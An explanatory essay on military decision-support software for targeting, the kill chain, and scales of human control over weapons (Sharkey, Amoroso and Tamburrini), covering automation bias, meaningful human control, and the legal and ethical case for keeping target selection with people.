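# Software that suggests targets while humans choose, and shared control of weapons

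## How targets are chosen and how the work can be divided

Armed forces use software to help them decide what to attack. A decision-support system gathers, sorts or ranks information and proposes targets or actions, but it cannot release a weapon itself. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human help. In arrangements between these two, a program may pick a target for a person to approve, or a weapon may attack unless a person stops it. A shared-control policy is a rule for dividing the work between the person and the machine in a given use of a weapon.

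Most military decision-support systems are still in development, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), but some are already used in wars. Israel has used programs named Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, Ukraine has Delta, and American forces have reportedly relied on the Maven Smart System against Iran. People disagree about how much of the decision remains with a person who chooses from a machine's list. Much depends on who drew up the list, how long the person had to study it, and what happens if he or she does nothing.

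### From detection to attack

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. The Air Force has since updated the edition this wording comes from, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026). A target is an entity or object that someone is considering for possible attack or other action. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), the most senior American officers, add that it must perform a function for the adversary, and they count people and organisations as well as buildings and equipment. So the word "target" on a screen does not mean that anyone has decided to attack. The decision to attack is called target selection, and carrying it out is called engagement.

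Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff identify early enough to include in a plan or in the air tasking order, the schedule of a day's missions. Analysts study the enemy's forces and propose candidates, intelligence agencies review the evidence, and staff check whether an attack would still serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war. Separate lists identify objects that forces may attack only under restrictions and objects they must not attack. The commander then approves a prioritized list of targets, and planners assign aircraft and weapons to them.

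Deliberate targeting covers targets found early enough to include in the plan, and dynamic targeting covers those found too late. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with things that move. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a building may be discovered only after the day's aircraft have taken off.

American doctrine divides dynamic targeting into six steps, known informally as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the find step, staff detect something that may deserve attack, such as a column of vehicles on a road. To fix it, they turn more sensors on it until they have identified it and know its position well enough to strike. They then track it to keep it in view. If the sensors lose it, staff must fix it again and perhaps find it again. Much of the judgement comes in the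 "target" step, when staff check the object against the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, estimate the likely harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. This step can take the longest. In the engage step, they confirm that the object is hostile and send the order to whoever operates the weapon. Finally, they use sensors to assess the result and may recommend another attack.

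The steps often overlap. For example, an armed drone can find and fix a vehicle at almost the same moment. Allies use nearly the same chain. In a reservation recorded with NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016), Italy described a version with an extra step, "exploit", and placed positive identification of a dynamic target in the fix step.

The whole sequence may have to fit into minutes. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that this means less coordination, less thought about fuses and angles of attack, and reliance on weapons that are already airborne and may not suit the target, all of which raise the risk to civilians and friendly troops. Software that promises to save time is therefore most attractive when people have the least time to check it.

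Several people usually share the human role in this process, including intelligence analysts, targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders. For a planned mission, the crew normally has authority to engage once the commander has approved the plan. For a dynamic target, the crew may need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft.

Whoever chooses targets has three duties under the law of war that matter throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as possible, and to call off the attack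 if it turns out to be unlawful.

### What the software does

Decision-support systems date from the 1970s. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the early ones relied on intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added expert knowledge. Newer systems instead learn patterns from large datasets. An invented case helps show what these systems do in targeting. A commander's sensors show forty vehicles on a road, some belonging to an enemy unit and some to civilians.

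The software first has to establish how many objects there are. A radar gives the position and speed of moving objects, a drone's camera shows shapes, and an antenna picks up radio signals. Fusion means working out which of these readings come from the same object and merging them into one track. If the program gets this wrong, one lorry appears twice, or a car and the military truck beside it appear as a single object. Commercial products draw on a wide range of sources. Wood and colleagues describe one, Palantir's MetaConstellation, that takes in satellite, radar and acoustic data, ships' identification signals, and social media posts.

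The next step is classification. Developers train a model on many labelled images, and it gives each new image a score for each category, such as 0.9 for "supply truck" and 0.05 for "bus". Someone has to set the score above which a vehicle counts as military. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer enemy vehicles but labels more civilian ones as military. The score measures how closely a vehicle resembles the training images, which may not settle whether the vehicle is a lawful target, because a lorry full of flour can look exactly like a lorry full of shells. People often can't be classified by their appearance, so a program may use their behaviour instead. Lavender reportedly gives each person a score based on phone records, online contacts and frequent changes of address.

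The software scores candidate targets and ranks them by score. A simple rule might multiply the program's confidence in a classification by a value that planners have assigned to that type of vehicle. A possible rocket launcher with a confidence of 0.6 and a value of 10 would score 6, while a supply truck with a confidence of 0.9 and a value of 3 would score 2.7. The launcher would rank higher even though its classification is much less certain, so an officer who reads the ranking as an order of certainty would misread it. Real scoring rules may combine many more factors.

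The order in which software ranks targets can influence people's choices even when they are free to ignore it. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey singles out ranked lists as a problem because people may favour the top item unless they have time and quiet to think.

Software can also match targets to weapons. The program compares each vehicle with the available aircraft, missiles or guns, using factors that staff would otherwise work through by hand, such as range, weather, fuel, munitions and the threat from enemy defences. It removes pairings that cannot work and ranks the rest. Instead of just "vehicle 17", the commander may then see "vehicle 17, with this aircraft and this bomb, in six minutes", which is much closer to an order that only needs approval.

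The most recent addition is the large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply. Developers advertise such models for drafting briefings and summarising reports. Palantir says that users of MetaConstellation can ask the system questions in plain English and ask it to clarify its output. An officer could ask why vehicle 17 is on the list and get a fluent answer, but the answer could be wrong. Kahn and colleagues point out that errors in current AI often look plausible rather than obviously wrong.

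These jobs depend on one another's results. If the fusion stage merges a civilian car with a truck, the car gets no score or list entry of its own, and anyone who looks only at the list won't notice that it is missing.

### Five levels of control

Sharkey took a scale for weapons from research on how people supervise machines. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini later modified it slightly. The borders between its levels are debatable. Their version is below, with a short name in front of each level.

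1. Full human control: a human engages with and selects targets, and initiates any attack.
2. Machine suggests, human chooses: a program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. Human approval: a program selects targets and a human must approve them before the attack.
4. Supervised autonomy: a program selects and engages targets under the supervision of a human who retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack.
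5. Full autonomy: a program selects targets and initiates an attack on the basis of goals that people set when they planned the mission or activated the weapon, with no human part after that.

In the example of the forty vehicles, the commander and her staff at level 1 look at the pictures and radar tracks themselves. They compile the candidates and she picks among them. If she does nothing, nobody is attacked. She may well overlook things because her staff, unlike a machine, can tire, and a tired staff will not study each of the forty vehicles carefully.

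At level 2 a program goes through the forty vehicles and lists twelve as probably military, with an image and a score for each. The commander can choose any of them, or none. As before, if she does nothing, there is no attack. She chooses from the program's list and doesn't see the other twenty-eight vehicles unless she goes back to the full picture. She has a chance to notice if one of the twelve is really a bus, but an enemy vehicle among the twenty-eight is harder to notice because nothing draws her eye to it.

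At level 3 the program compiles the candidates and selects one, vehicle 17, for the commander to approve or reject. If she rejects it or does not respond, there is no attack, just as at level 2. But she no longer compares vehicle 17 with others and only decides whether there is a reason to refuse it.

At level 4, an attack no longer needs the commander's approval. The program compiles a list of targets, picks from it and begins the attack, while the commander watches a display and can override or abort. If she is distracted, the link fails, or she cannot decide in time, the attack goes ahead.

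At level 5, the commander sets the area, the period and the types of vehicle that the weapon may strike in advance. The program then compiles a list of targets and chooses among them, and the attack goes ahead regardless of what she does at that point. If a school bus enters the area an hour after launch, she may not learn of it.

A level describes a way of using a weapon, not the weapon itself. In principle, the same drone could operate at level 2 over a town and at level 4 against incoming missiles, and a shared-control policy would set which level applies where. A decision-support system by itself can support only levels 2 and 3, because at levels 4 and 5 the program must also be able to start the attack.

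The phrase "human in the loop" is too loose to distinguish these cases. At levels 1, 2 and 3, no attack happens unless a person acts, so all three have a human in the loop, whether that person searched the road for an hour or pressed "yes" after ten seconds. Writers on the subject usually describe level 4 as "on the loop". If planning counts as part of the loop, even level 5 has a human in it, because somebody drew the area on the map. An official who promises a human in the loop has promised only that a person does something at some point. The promise leaves open whether that person compiles, picks or merely consents. If planning counts, it also leaves open what happens if the person does nothing.

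The person at levels 2 and 3 can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of commission, where the person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The commander makes an error of commission if she attacks a bus because the program listed it as a troop carrier, and an error of omission if she ignores a launcher because it was not on the list. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. This can also kill civilians, for example if the program correctly marks a vehicle as a bus but the commander trusts her own contrary impression and attacks it.

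Meaningful human control is the demand that human control over attacks be more than a formality. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Many governments have since adopted versions of the idea, partly because it commits them to little until "meaningful" is defined. Sharkey, who is more specific than most, says the commander must know the target area and its context at the time of the attack, be able to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned, take an active mental part in it, have enough time to weigh the target's significance and the likely incidental harm, and have a means of stopping the attack quickly. By that standard, a commander who picks four vehicles from a list of twelve in half a minute, without a view of the road, does not have meaningful control over the attack, even though she chose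 the targets.

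## Where the lines between the five levels run

The scale that Sharkey adapted for weapons comes from research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people control such vehicles remotely, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Engineers had begun to hand parts of this work to computers. For example, an operator could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt and later have the arm repeat them by pressing a button. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten levels by how much of the deciding and acting the computer took over.

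*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale in a form that later writers often copy. The table shortens that wording, calls the ten levels "steps" to avoid confusion with the five weapon levels, and lists the nearest weapon level for each step, though the match is approximate.

| Step | What the computer does | Nearest weapon level |
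|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person takes all decisions and actions | 1 |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | 2 |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | 2 |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | 3 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | 3 |
| 6 | Allows the person a restricted time to veto, then acts | 4 |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | 4 or 5 |
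| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | 5 |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | 5 |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | 5 |

Sharkey's levels most clearly resemble the ten-step scale at level 4, where the person has "restricted time to veto", almost the same wording as step 6. He combines the last four steps into level 5. Those steps differ mainly in what the computer tells the person after it acts, which matters less once a missile has struck.

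He loses more by merging steps 2 and 3. His level 2 includes both a commander who receives a table of all forty vehicles on the road and one who receives only twelve of them. The first can miss a vehicle only by overlooking it, but the program has already dropped twenty-eight before the second sees the list. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software for exploring data, calls the narrower kind of offer "a strategically curated set".

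Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) explains that a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Fusion and classification belong to the analysis stage. Sharkey's scale covers only the choice of target and the attack, so software could do nearly all the gathering and analysis at any of his five levels, including level 1.

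### What Amoroso and Tamburrini changed

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini changed Sharkey's scale mainly at levels 4 and 5. The change at level 4 is larger than it looks.

In Sharkey's version of level 4, the program picks a target and the commander has a limited time, perhaps twenty seconds, to veto the attack before the missile launches. Amoroso and Tamburrini require only a supervisor who can override or abort the attack, which may already be under way when she steps in. Their level 4 can therefore include weapons such as Phalanx, a gun on American warships that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches. Waiting for a veto could leave the ship too little time to shoot the missile down. On the older scale, their level 4 covers step 6 and those cases of step 7 in which the person can still stop what the machine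 has begun.

Sharkey's definition specified that the supervisor has little time to act, and the new wording leaves this out. It therefore puts a supervisor with five minutes at the same level as one with two seconds, though the second may have no real power. She can stop a gun from firing again but can't call back a shell it has already fired. In other cases the new wording gives the supervisor longer to intervene, because a power to abort may last for a missile's whole flight, while a veto in Sharkey's sense ends at launch.

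Sharkey defines level 5 as a program selecting a target and starting the attack "without human involvement". Amoroso and Tamburrini write "without further human involvement" and mention the goals that people set beforehand. Their 2020 paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, equates this level with "boxed autonomy", in which people fix the kinds of target, the area and the period in advance. The revised wording prevents an argument that an official could make under Sharkey's, that no weapon is ever at level 5 because somebody always sets such limits.

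The definitions also differ at level 1. Sharkey's guidelines require that a human "deliberates about a target before initiating any attack", but Amoroso and Tamburrini's later definition doesn't require deliberation. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, an officer who searches the road himself and fires at the first lorry he sees is at level 1 but has done his job badly. For Sharkey, he doesn't meet the requirements of level 1, and he doesn't fit any other level either, because no program proposed the lorry.

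### The three borders

Levels 1 and 2 differ in whether people or software compile the list of candidate targets. The commander may do the same thing at both levels, such as picking four vehicles from a list of twelve without hurry. But Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them, and here her staff go from searching a road to checking a list. If vehicle 23 is missing from a list an officer made, the commander can ask him why he left it out, but a program may not provide an explanation she can use.

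Calling level 1 shared control may seem odd, since Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves say that the weapon's autonomy is "totally absent" there. Engineers usually use the term for a more active kind of sharing. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), which deals with systems that join people and machines, shared control means that both contribute to a task and the balance of authority between them shifts as it goes on. Partly automated driving is a familiar example. Target selection at level 1 does not work this way.

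The label still makes sense for a policy that gives all of target selection to the person, because such a policy divides the work, with the machine's share of selection set at zero. The machine also usually does something after the person decides, since a guided missile steers itself. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), at the lowest levels of the 1978 scale the person likewise did everything until the computer took over to carry out the decision. In the 2000 wording, the person makes every decision and takes every action. Level 1 for weapons is closer to the 1978 version. Even at level 2, the person and the program mostly take turns, with the program listing targets, the person choosing, and the missile then flying.

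Levels 2 and 3 differ in the question the person has to answer. At level 2, she decides which vehicles are most worth attacking and can compare them with each other. Vehicle 17 may look like a rocket launcher until she sees vehicle 9, which looks much more like one. At level 3, she says yes or no to vehicle 17 without that comparison. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's terms, the weapon system now selects the target and the person controls engagement. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* describes a person in this position as complying or not complying with a proposed decision, so the outcome depends on how far she trusts the machine.

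A program could also propose all forty vehicles one at a time. If the commander can delay her answers and return to earlier proposals, she is comparing vehicles, and the arrangement belongs at level 2. If each proposal disappears once she answers it, she is making forty separate level 3 decisions.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. The two screens may look the same, with a picture of vehicle 17, a countdown from twenty and two buttons. When the countdown ends, the proposal lapses at level 3, while at level 4, in Sharkey's version, the missile launches. So a time limit alone does not determine the level. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* mentions a program that proposes merging or splitting groups of documents and gives the user some time to accept or decline. To assign a level to a weapon that worked like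 this, one would have to know what it did when the time ran out.

One line separates weapons that need a person's approval to fire from weapons that fire unless a person intervenes. It is the sharpest of the three because an inspector can find it without knowing what anyone was thinking, by leaving the operator's chair empty during a trial and seeing whether the weapon fires. Sharkey argues that an attack that goes ahead unless somebody intervenes undermines the presumptions by which the law of war protects civilians.

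### Lists that are hard to place

A program may search the forty vehicles and list only one. The list is still labelled "candidates", but level 2 requires alternative targets, and here there are none. The commander can only answer yes or no, so she is at level 3. The same software with the same settings could put her at level 2 in the morning, when twelve vehicles pass its threshold, and at level 3 in the afternoon, when only one does. The older scale also separates suggesting a single option from acting on it. At step 4 the computer suggests one alternative and leaves the rest to the person, while at step 5 it carries out the suggestion if she approves. A commander who must still call an aircraft and brief its crew has more chances to reconsider, but she has none if her approval launches the missile.

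The five levels also don't distinguish a ranked list from an unranked one, or ranking from narrowing. A scale for air traffic control on the aviation safety site SKYbrary gives ranking its own level. The computer there may suggest many ways of doing a task, put them in order of priority, or recommend one. Ranking differs from narrowing because a ranked table of all forty vehicles still shows every vehicle but draws attention to those at the top. An unranked list of twelve leaves out the other twenty-eight but does much less to direct attention among the twelve.

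If the program highlights the top vehicle, number 17, and puts an "attack" button beside it, whether this is still level 2 depends on how much harder it is to choose another vehicle, though no exact amount of extra effort separates the levels. If the commander can select vehicle 9 with one touch, just as she can vehicle 17, she can compare them on equal terms. If she must close a window, open the full list and write down why she departed from the recommendation, she is in practice answering yes or no to vehicle 17, and level 3 describes her position better.

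Even a complete list can also prevent comparison if it is too long to take in. A commander with ten minutes to review four hundred vehicles has a second and a half for each. She can read only the top of the list, which brings back the problem of ranking, or ask the software to show only vehicles with high scores, which lets the program narrow the list. Or she can approve the whole batch at once, but a single approval for four hundred of the program's selections is level 3 at best. If the attacks then follow over several hours with no further approval, she may also find that doing nothing no longer stops any of them. The later attacks then move towards level 4, or to level 5 if nobody who could call them off is watching.

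A list of candidates is hardest to place when nobody recognises it as a list. For example, the staff may search the radar picture themselves, as at level 1, after the software has already removed some of the tracks. The level then depends largely on why the software removed them. If it drops everything slower than walking pace, because most such returns come from swaying trees, it only limits what the staff can see, as binoculars do. The staff may miss a slow-moving launcher, but no program has judged what the launcher is, so this is still level 1. If the software instead drops every track that it classifies as civilian, it has compiled the candidates, which makes this level 2 even if the staff later write their list by hand and the procedure calls it level 1.

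A filtered picture is worse for the commander than an open list of twelve, because it is the only picture she has. The list at least reminds her that a program has made a selection, and she can go back to the full picture. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* claims that well-judged trust matters more when a machine proposes decisions or acts than when it gathers and analyses information, because a person has to comply with a proposal or refuse it. But a filter gives the commander nothing to refuse, so she may never ask whether she should trust it.

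### Munitions that find their own way

Many guided munitions are "fire-and-forget", meaning they home in on a target after launch without further guidance from the person who fired them. Most lock on to a target that a person has already picked. If the target drives off, the missile follows it but does not switch to another. This is level 1 because the machine does much of the work of carrying out the attack but does not help select the target. If the person picked the target from a program's list, the same missile is part of a level 2 attack. Some Ukrainian drones raise a similar question, since the pilot picks a target and software flies the last stretch.

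A salvo is only slightly harder to classify. An operator fires six missiles at a line of six tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same one. This is better described as level 1, because the operator has already chosen all six tanks and the missiles only divide them among themselves. On a literal reading it would be level 5, because each missile determines which tank it will strike.

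That reasoning fails for a missile that searches for targets. Brimstone, a British air-launched missile, can search inside a "kill box", an area the operator has marked. It cannot loiter, so the operator must be fairly sure that the box contains a valid target, or the missile will be wasted. The operator chooses the area and the type of target, and the missile finds the particular vehicle. If a second vehicle of the same shape drives into the box, the missile may strike that one instead. In this mode Brimstone is at level 5. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts the dual-mode Brimstone among existing autonomous weapons, a classification that Amoroso and Tamburrini repeat.

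An earlier version of the Brimstone missile could only select targets itself, which did not fit the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify its existing missiles so that a person could select the target with a laser. The modified missile can attack at level 1 or level 5, depending on the mode its operator chooses.

The kill box also shows a weakness in the scale, because a level 5 weapon can differ little in practice from one at the opposite end. If an operator draws the box around a stretch of road where a camera shows three tanks and nothing else, and the missile arrives within a minute, he knows what it will hit almost as well as if he had locked it on to each tank. Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that is also at level 5 by definition, patrols an area for several hours in search of targets. By the end of a patrol, people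 and vehicles may be in the area that nobody knew about at launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow for this difference with an exception for boxes so narrow in space and time that the choice of target is reliably traceable to a person. They don't say how narrow that is in metres or minutes, and the answer probably depends on how quickly things change on the ground.

### Objections to the scale

One objection is that the levels describe an interface and do little to measure the quality of a decision. A commander at level 2 may have half a minute to consider twelve vehicles, while one at level 3 may have an hour to consider a single vehicle, with live video and a lawyer beside him. The second commander is likely to make the better decision, although he ranks lower on the scale.

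Evidence from other fields supports the worry. Jamieson and Skraaning draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in which people worked with automation on complex process control tasks. They report that models of this kind were of little use in predicting how well people performed. They did not study weapons, but there is no obvious reason to expect a scale that predicts poorly in a simulated control room to do better in a command post. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

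*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further and calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting". A single scale shows every gain in automation as a loss of human control. The paper proposes measuring the two separately, so that a design can score high on both. For example, given the forty vehicles, a program could list twelve and also mark the five it nearly included, with its reasons for leaving them out. That is more automation than a bare list, and it gives the commander more control. The five weapon levels have the same defect as the ten-level scale, since Amoroso and Tamburrini order them by decreasing human control and increasing machine control.

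Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the quality of a person's involvement is a separate requirement. To meet it, they ask for training, so that operators know where a system is likely to fail, and for software that presents its data in terms people can understand and gives reasons for its proposals. They warn that neither training nor design can replace "control privileges", the powers that only a person may exercise. Each level is a list of these powers. A rushed commander at level 2 can prevent an attack by hesitating over it, even if she uses that power badly, but a highly trained supervisor at level 4 cannot, because hesitation has no effect there.

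The reply succeeds, but it limits what one can claim for the scale. The levels then describe what a person may do and leave open whether she is able to do it well. Sharkey avoids that gap by requiring deliberation at level 1, which makes the quality of her judgment part of the definition. But an inspector can then no longer determine the level from the equipment and the rules alone, and has to find out whether the officer actually deliberated.

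A second objection is that one system can work at several levels. One program in the review of data-exploration software normally offers several options but also has a module that recommends just one. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, the levels are variants of a single design, each defined by the actions available to the automation. A drone might offer its operator a list of vehicles while flying to the target area, then select one itself once there and ask for approval.

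A level belongs to a use of a weapon, not to the drone itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini speak of "each single use", but it is unclear what counts as a single use when one drone attacks six vehicles in an hour. The attack on one target seems the most workable unit, because all three borders concern how a particular target came under attack. If the arrangement changes during that attack, the level depends on the power the person still has just before the attack becomes irreversible. If a plan puts a drone at level 4, but the radio link to the supervisor fails and the drone flies on and strikes, the attack took place at level 5 because nobody could have overridden it.

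## The argument for making human selection the default

Sharkey, Amoroso and Tamburrini all want a person to choose the target in most attacks. They would let a program draw up a list of targets, at least under some conditions, but are much more reluctant to let it choose one. Sharkey argues mainly from psychology, while Amoroso and Tamburrini start from law and ethics and allow more exceptions.

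### Quick and slow reasoning

Sharkey borrows a distinction between two kinds of reasoning from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People use quick, automatic reasoning to ride a bicycle or return a tennis ball, but they need slower deliberation for something like a diplomatic decision. Automatic reasoning comes first, and people can override it, but deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or time pressure easily disrupts it.

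Sharkey lists four habits of automatic reasoning that are dangerous in targeting. People settle on one reading of an ambiguous scene and stop doubting it. They invent causes and intentions to connect fragments of information, so they can mistake farmhands loading muck rakes onto a truck for fighters loading rifles. They tend to believe suggestions, including a computer's, and then look for confirmation. They also overlook missing evidence, so they can mistake a man firing a rifle for a fighter because they haven't seen the wolf hunting his goats.

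Approving a target differs from choosing one mainly because people tend to believe suggestions. A commander can approve vehicle 17 without thinking about it. To choose among twelve vehicles, she needs a reason to prefer one, and looking for that reason may lead her to deliberate, unless she simply picks the first on the list. Sharkey rejects level 3 because experiments have found automation bias there, and level 4 because a short time to veto encourages all four habits at once. He also rejects level 5. He says only that level 2 "could be acceptable", provided that the person actually deliberates.

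A commander needs more than a list of twelve vehicles to meet any of Sharkey's conditions for adequate control. To know the target area at the time of the attack, she needs a current picture of the road that shows whatever is next to each vehicle. To react to changes, she needs that picture to keep updating after she has chosen, so that she notices if a bus pulls up beside vehicle 17. To take an active part and weigh each target, she needs a short enough list and few enough distractions to consider whether each attack is lawful and necessary. Whether she can stop an attack quickly depends on the weapon.

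An unhurried commander with live video could also meet most of these conditions at level 3. Sharkey's psychological argument is therefore a strong case against haste and thin evidence, but it gives weaker support for preferring a list of targets to a single proposal, a preference that rests mainly on the experiments.

### Three roles for a person

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control is meaningful only if people fill three roles: fail-safe actor, accountability attractor and moral agency enactor. They first made this argument in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), then at greater length in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021).

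A person serving as a fail-safe actor catches a weapon's errors before they kill civilians. Image-recognition programs can make mistakes that no soldier would make. In tests designed to fool them, such programs have mistaken a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that robots might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a person would still be useful even if robots did better on average. People and machines make different errors, so a person can catch some of the machine's errors even if she makes more errors than it does. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest calling this the "Petrov condition", after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

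This argument is strongest when the person can only refuse attacks. If she wrongly refuses one, she usually spares civilians, although a launcher she leaves intact may later fire on a town. If she can also add targets, her mistakes can kill people the machine would not have targeted.

An accountability attractor is someone a court can hold responsible. Guilt for a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. Suppose a level 5 weapon destroys an ambulance. The commander did not pick the target, the programmer knew nothing about the location, and the manufacturer sold a weapon that had passed its tests. Each has a plausible defence, so a court might convict nobody of an act that would have been a crime if a soldier had chosen the target.

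The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this worry is manageable. She argues that a conscientious officer sends such a weapon only where she knows it will behave acceptably, and is to blame if she sends it anywhere else. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she often cannot know this on a crowded, fast-changing battlefield, which gives her an honest excuse. They also reject the idea that the state could simply compensate the victims, because that would repair some of the harm without condemning the person who did wrong.

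The human's role as moral agency enactor is meant to protect human dignity. On this view, decisions about a person's life, body and property should be made by someone who can recognise him as a person, whether he is an enemy soldier or a civilian. If a machine decides, the victim has no fellow human being to appeal to. Burri objects that a lion does not insult its prey by hunting it, and that a robot following its program is no more disrespectful. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a machine can at best check whether a target is lawful, which is different from weighing whether to take a life.

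Of the three arguments, only the one from dignity would still apply to a weapon that never made a mistake. Someone who cares only about the number of casualties will reject it, but could accept the other two.

### From roles to rules

No single level of control suits every weapon, so Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes a use of a weapon under three headings. "What" covers the mission: whether it is defensive or offensive, whether the targets are planned or newly found, and whether they include people. "Where" covers the surroundings, especially whether civilians or friendly troops are present and how quickly conditions change. "How" covers the weapon's abilities, such as patrolling for hours, learning from data or moving in a swarm. The "then" part gives the level of control the law would require.

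By default, every attack would have to take place at level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions by treaty, each written as a rule of this kind. The table shows what Amoroso and Tamburrini think such rules should reflect.

| Use of the weapon | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purely defensive, against objects such as incoming missiles | 4 may be enough | It does not select people as targets |
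| Attack on a target planned in advance | 3 may be enough | People have already chosen the target, and the operator confirms that nothing important has changed |
| Attack on people, or on vehicles with people inside, where there are no civilians, as in some deserts | 3 may be enough | Somebody must check whether the people are wounded or surrendering |
| Weapon that patrols, learns or swarms | Towards 1 or 2 | Its behaviour is harder to predict |
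| Any use without an agreed exception | 1 or 2 | Default |

They exclude level 5, apart from attacks confined so tightly in space and time that a person has in effect chosen the target.

The default determines how a weapon that nobody foresaw may be used. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable by design, and allowing the rest under strict limits. An unforeseen weapon outside the two bans could operate at level 4 if it respected the limits. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule, it would have to stay at level 1 or 2 until states agreed otherwise. They compare their rule to the precautionary principle in environmental law, which calls for protective measures before anyone has proved the harm.

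One of their rules allows level 4 if a weapon only defends against objects and works in a "sufficiently structured" setting. Suppose a warship in the open sea has an automatic gun that shoots down missiles. Its targets carry no people, which satisfies the "what" part. No airliners or friendly helicopters are nearby, which satisfies the "where" part. The gun fires at anything that approaches above a certain speed and on a certain course. It neither learns nor patrols, so nothing in the "how" part requires a higher level. A sailor may therefore supervise it.

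The arrangement fills the three roles reasonably well. The sailor can stop the gun if it turns on the wrong object, though perhaps not before the first burst. He and the captain who switched it on can both answer for what it does. As long as the gun fires only at missiles, it does not decide whether a person should die.

Now the ship enters a harbour where ferries and helicopters come and go. The setting is no longer structured, so the exception lapses and the default applies again. A person would have to choose each missile as a target, and there isn't time for that. The navy would have to switch the gun off or persuade other states to agree on a rule for harbours. Amoroso and Tamburrini deliberately place this burden on whoever wants less human control, but a captain who expects an attack in port may find it heavy. They also don't say how much traffic makes a setting unstructured, which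 the captain would need to know.

A small change in wording can alter which weapons an exception covers. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini suggested level 4 for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions". A border sentry gun fits that description even though it fires at people, yet in the same paper they asked for at least level 3 for such a gun in South Korea. The 2021 version restricts the exception to defence against objects, which removes the conflict.

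The exception for planned attacks is harder to reconcile with Sharkey, who rejects level 3 altogether. But if staff spent two days choosing a particular hangar, the program did not really select it. The operator's approval is a late check on a human choice, so the attack is closer to level 1 than the table suggests.

### Control at the planning stage

A rival view is that people can exercise enough control before launch. Two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on foreign affairs and the CAVV on international law, set it out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). They distinguish a "narrow loop", in which a weapon selects and attacks a particular target, from a "wider loop" that covers the whole targeting process. Before a level 5 weapon takes off, people have set the objective, picked the type of target and the weapon, fixed the area and the period, and considered the harm to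 civilians. In the advisers' view, the weapon makes no decisions and only carries out rules that people wrote.

AIV and CAVV accept that this moves the real decision earlier, to when the commander decides to deploy and activate the weapon. She must therefore understand the risks at that point, including how likely the sensors are to misread a signal and whether the settings could allow attacks on the wrong objects.

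The Dutch government adopted the idea of the wider loop and added that people would assess the effects after the attack. It distinguished autonomous weapons, which it considered under meaningful human control if used responsibly, from fully autonomous weapons, which it rejected. According to the government's record of its exchange with parliament, the green party GroenLinks objected that the minimum should be a person "on the loop", which corresponds to level 4. Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology has since defended a position close to the government's, that armed forces may sometimes use weapons that select and attack targets without human input or oversight at the time.

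Amoroso and Tamburrini grant that planning can be enough for a target that is known in advance and reliably mapped. It helps much less with targets that appear during an operation. The state owes care to civilians throughout the attack, but under the Dutch approach its agents may no longer be able to influence events by the time civilians arrive.

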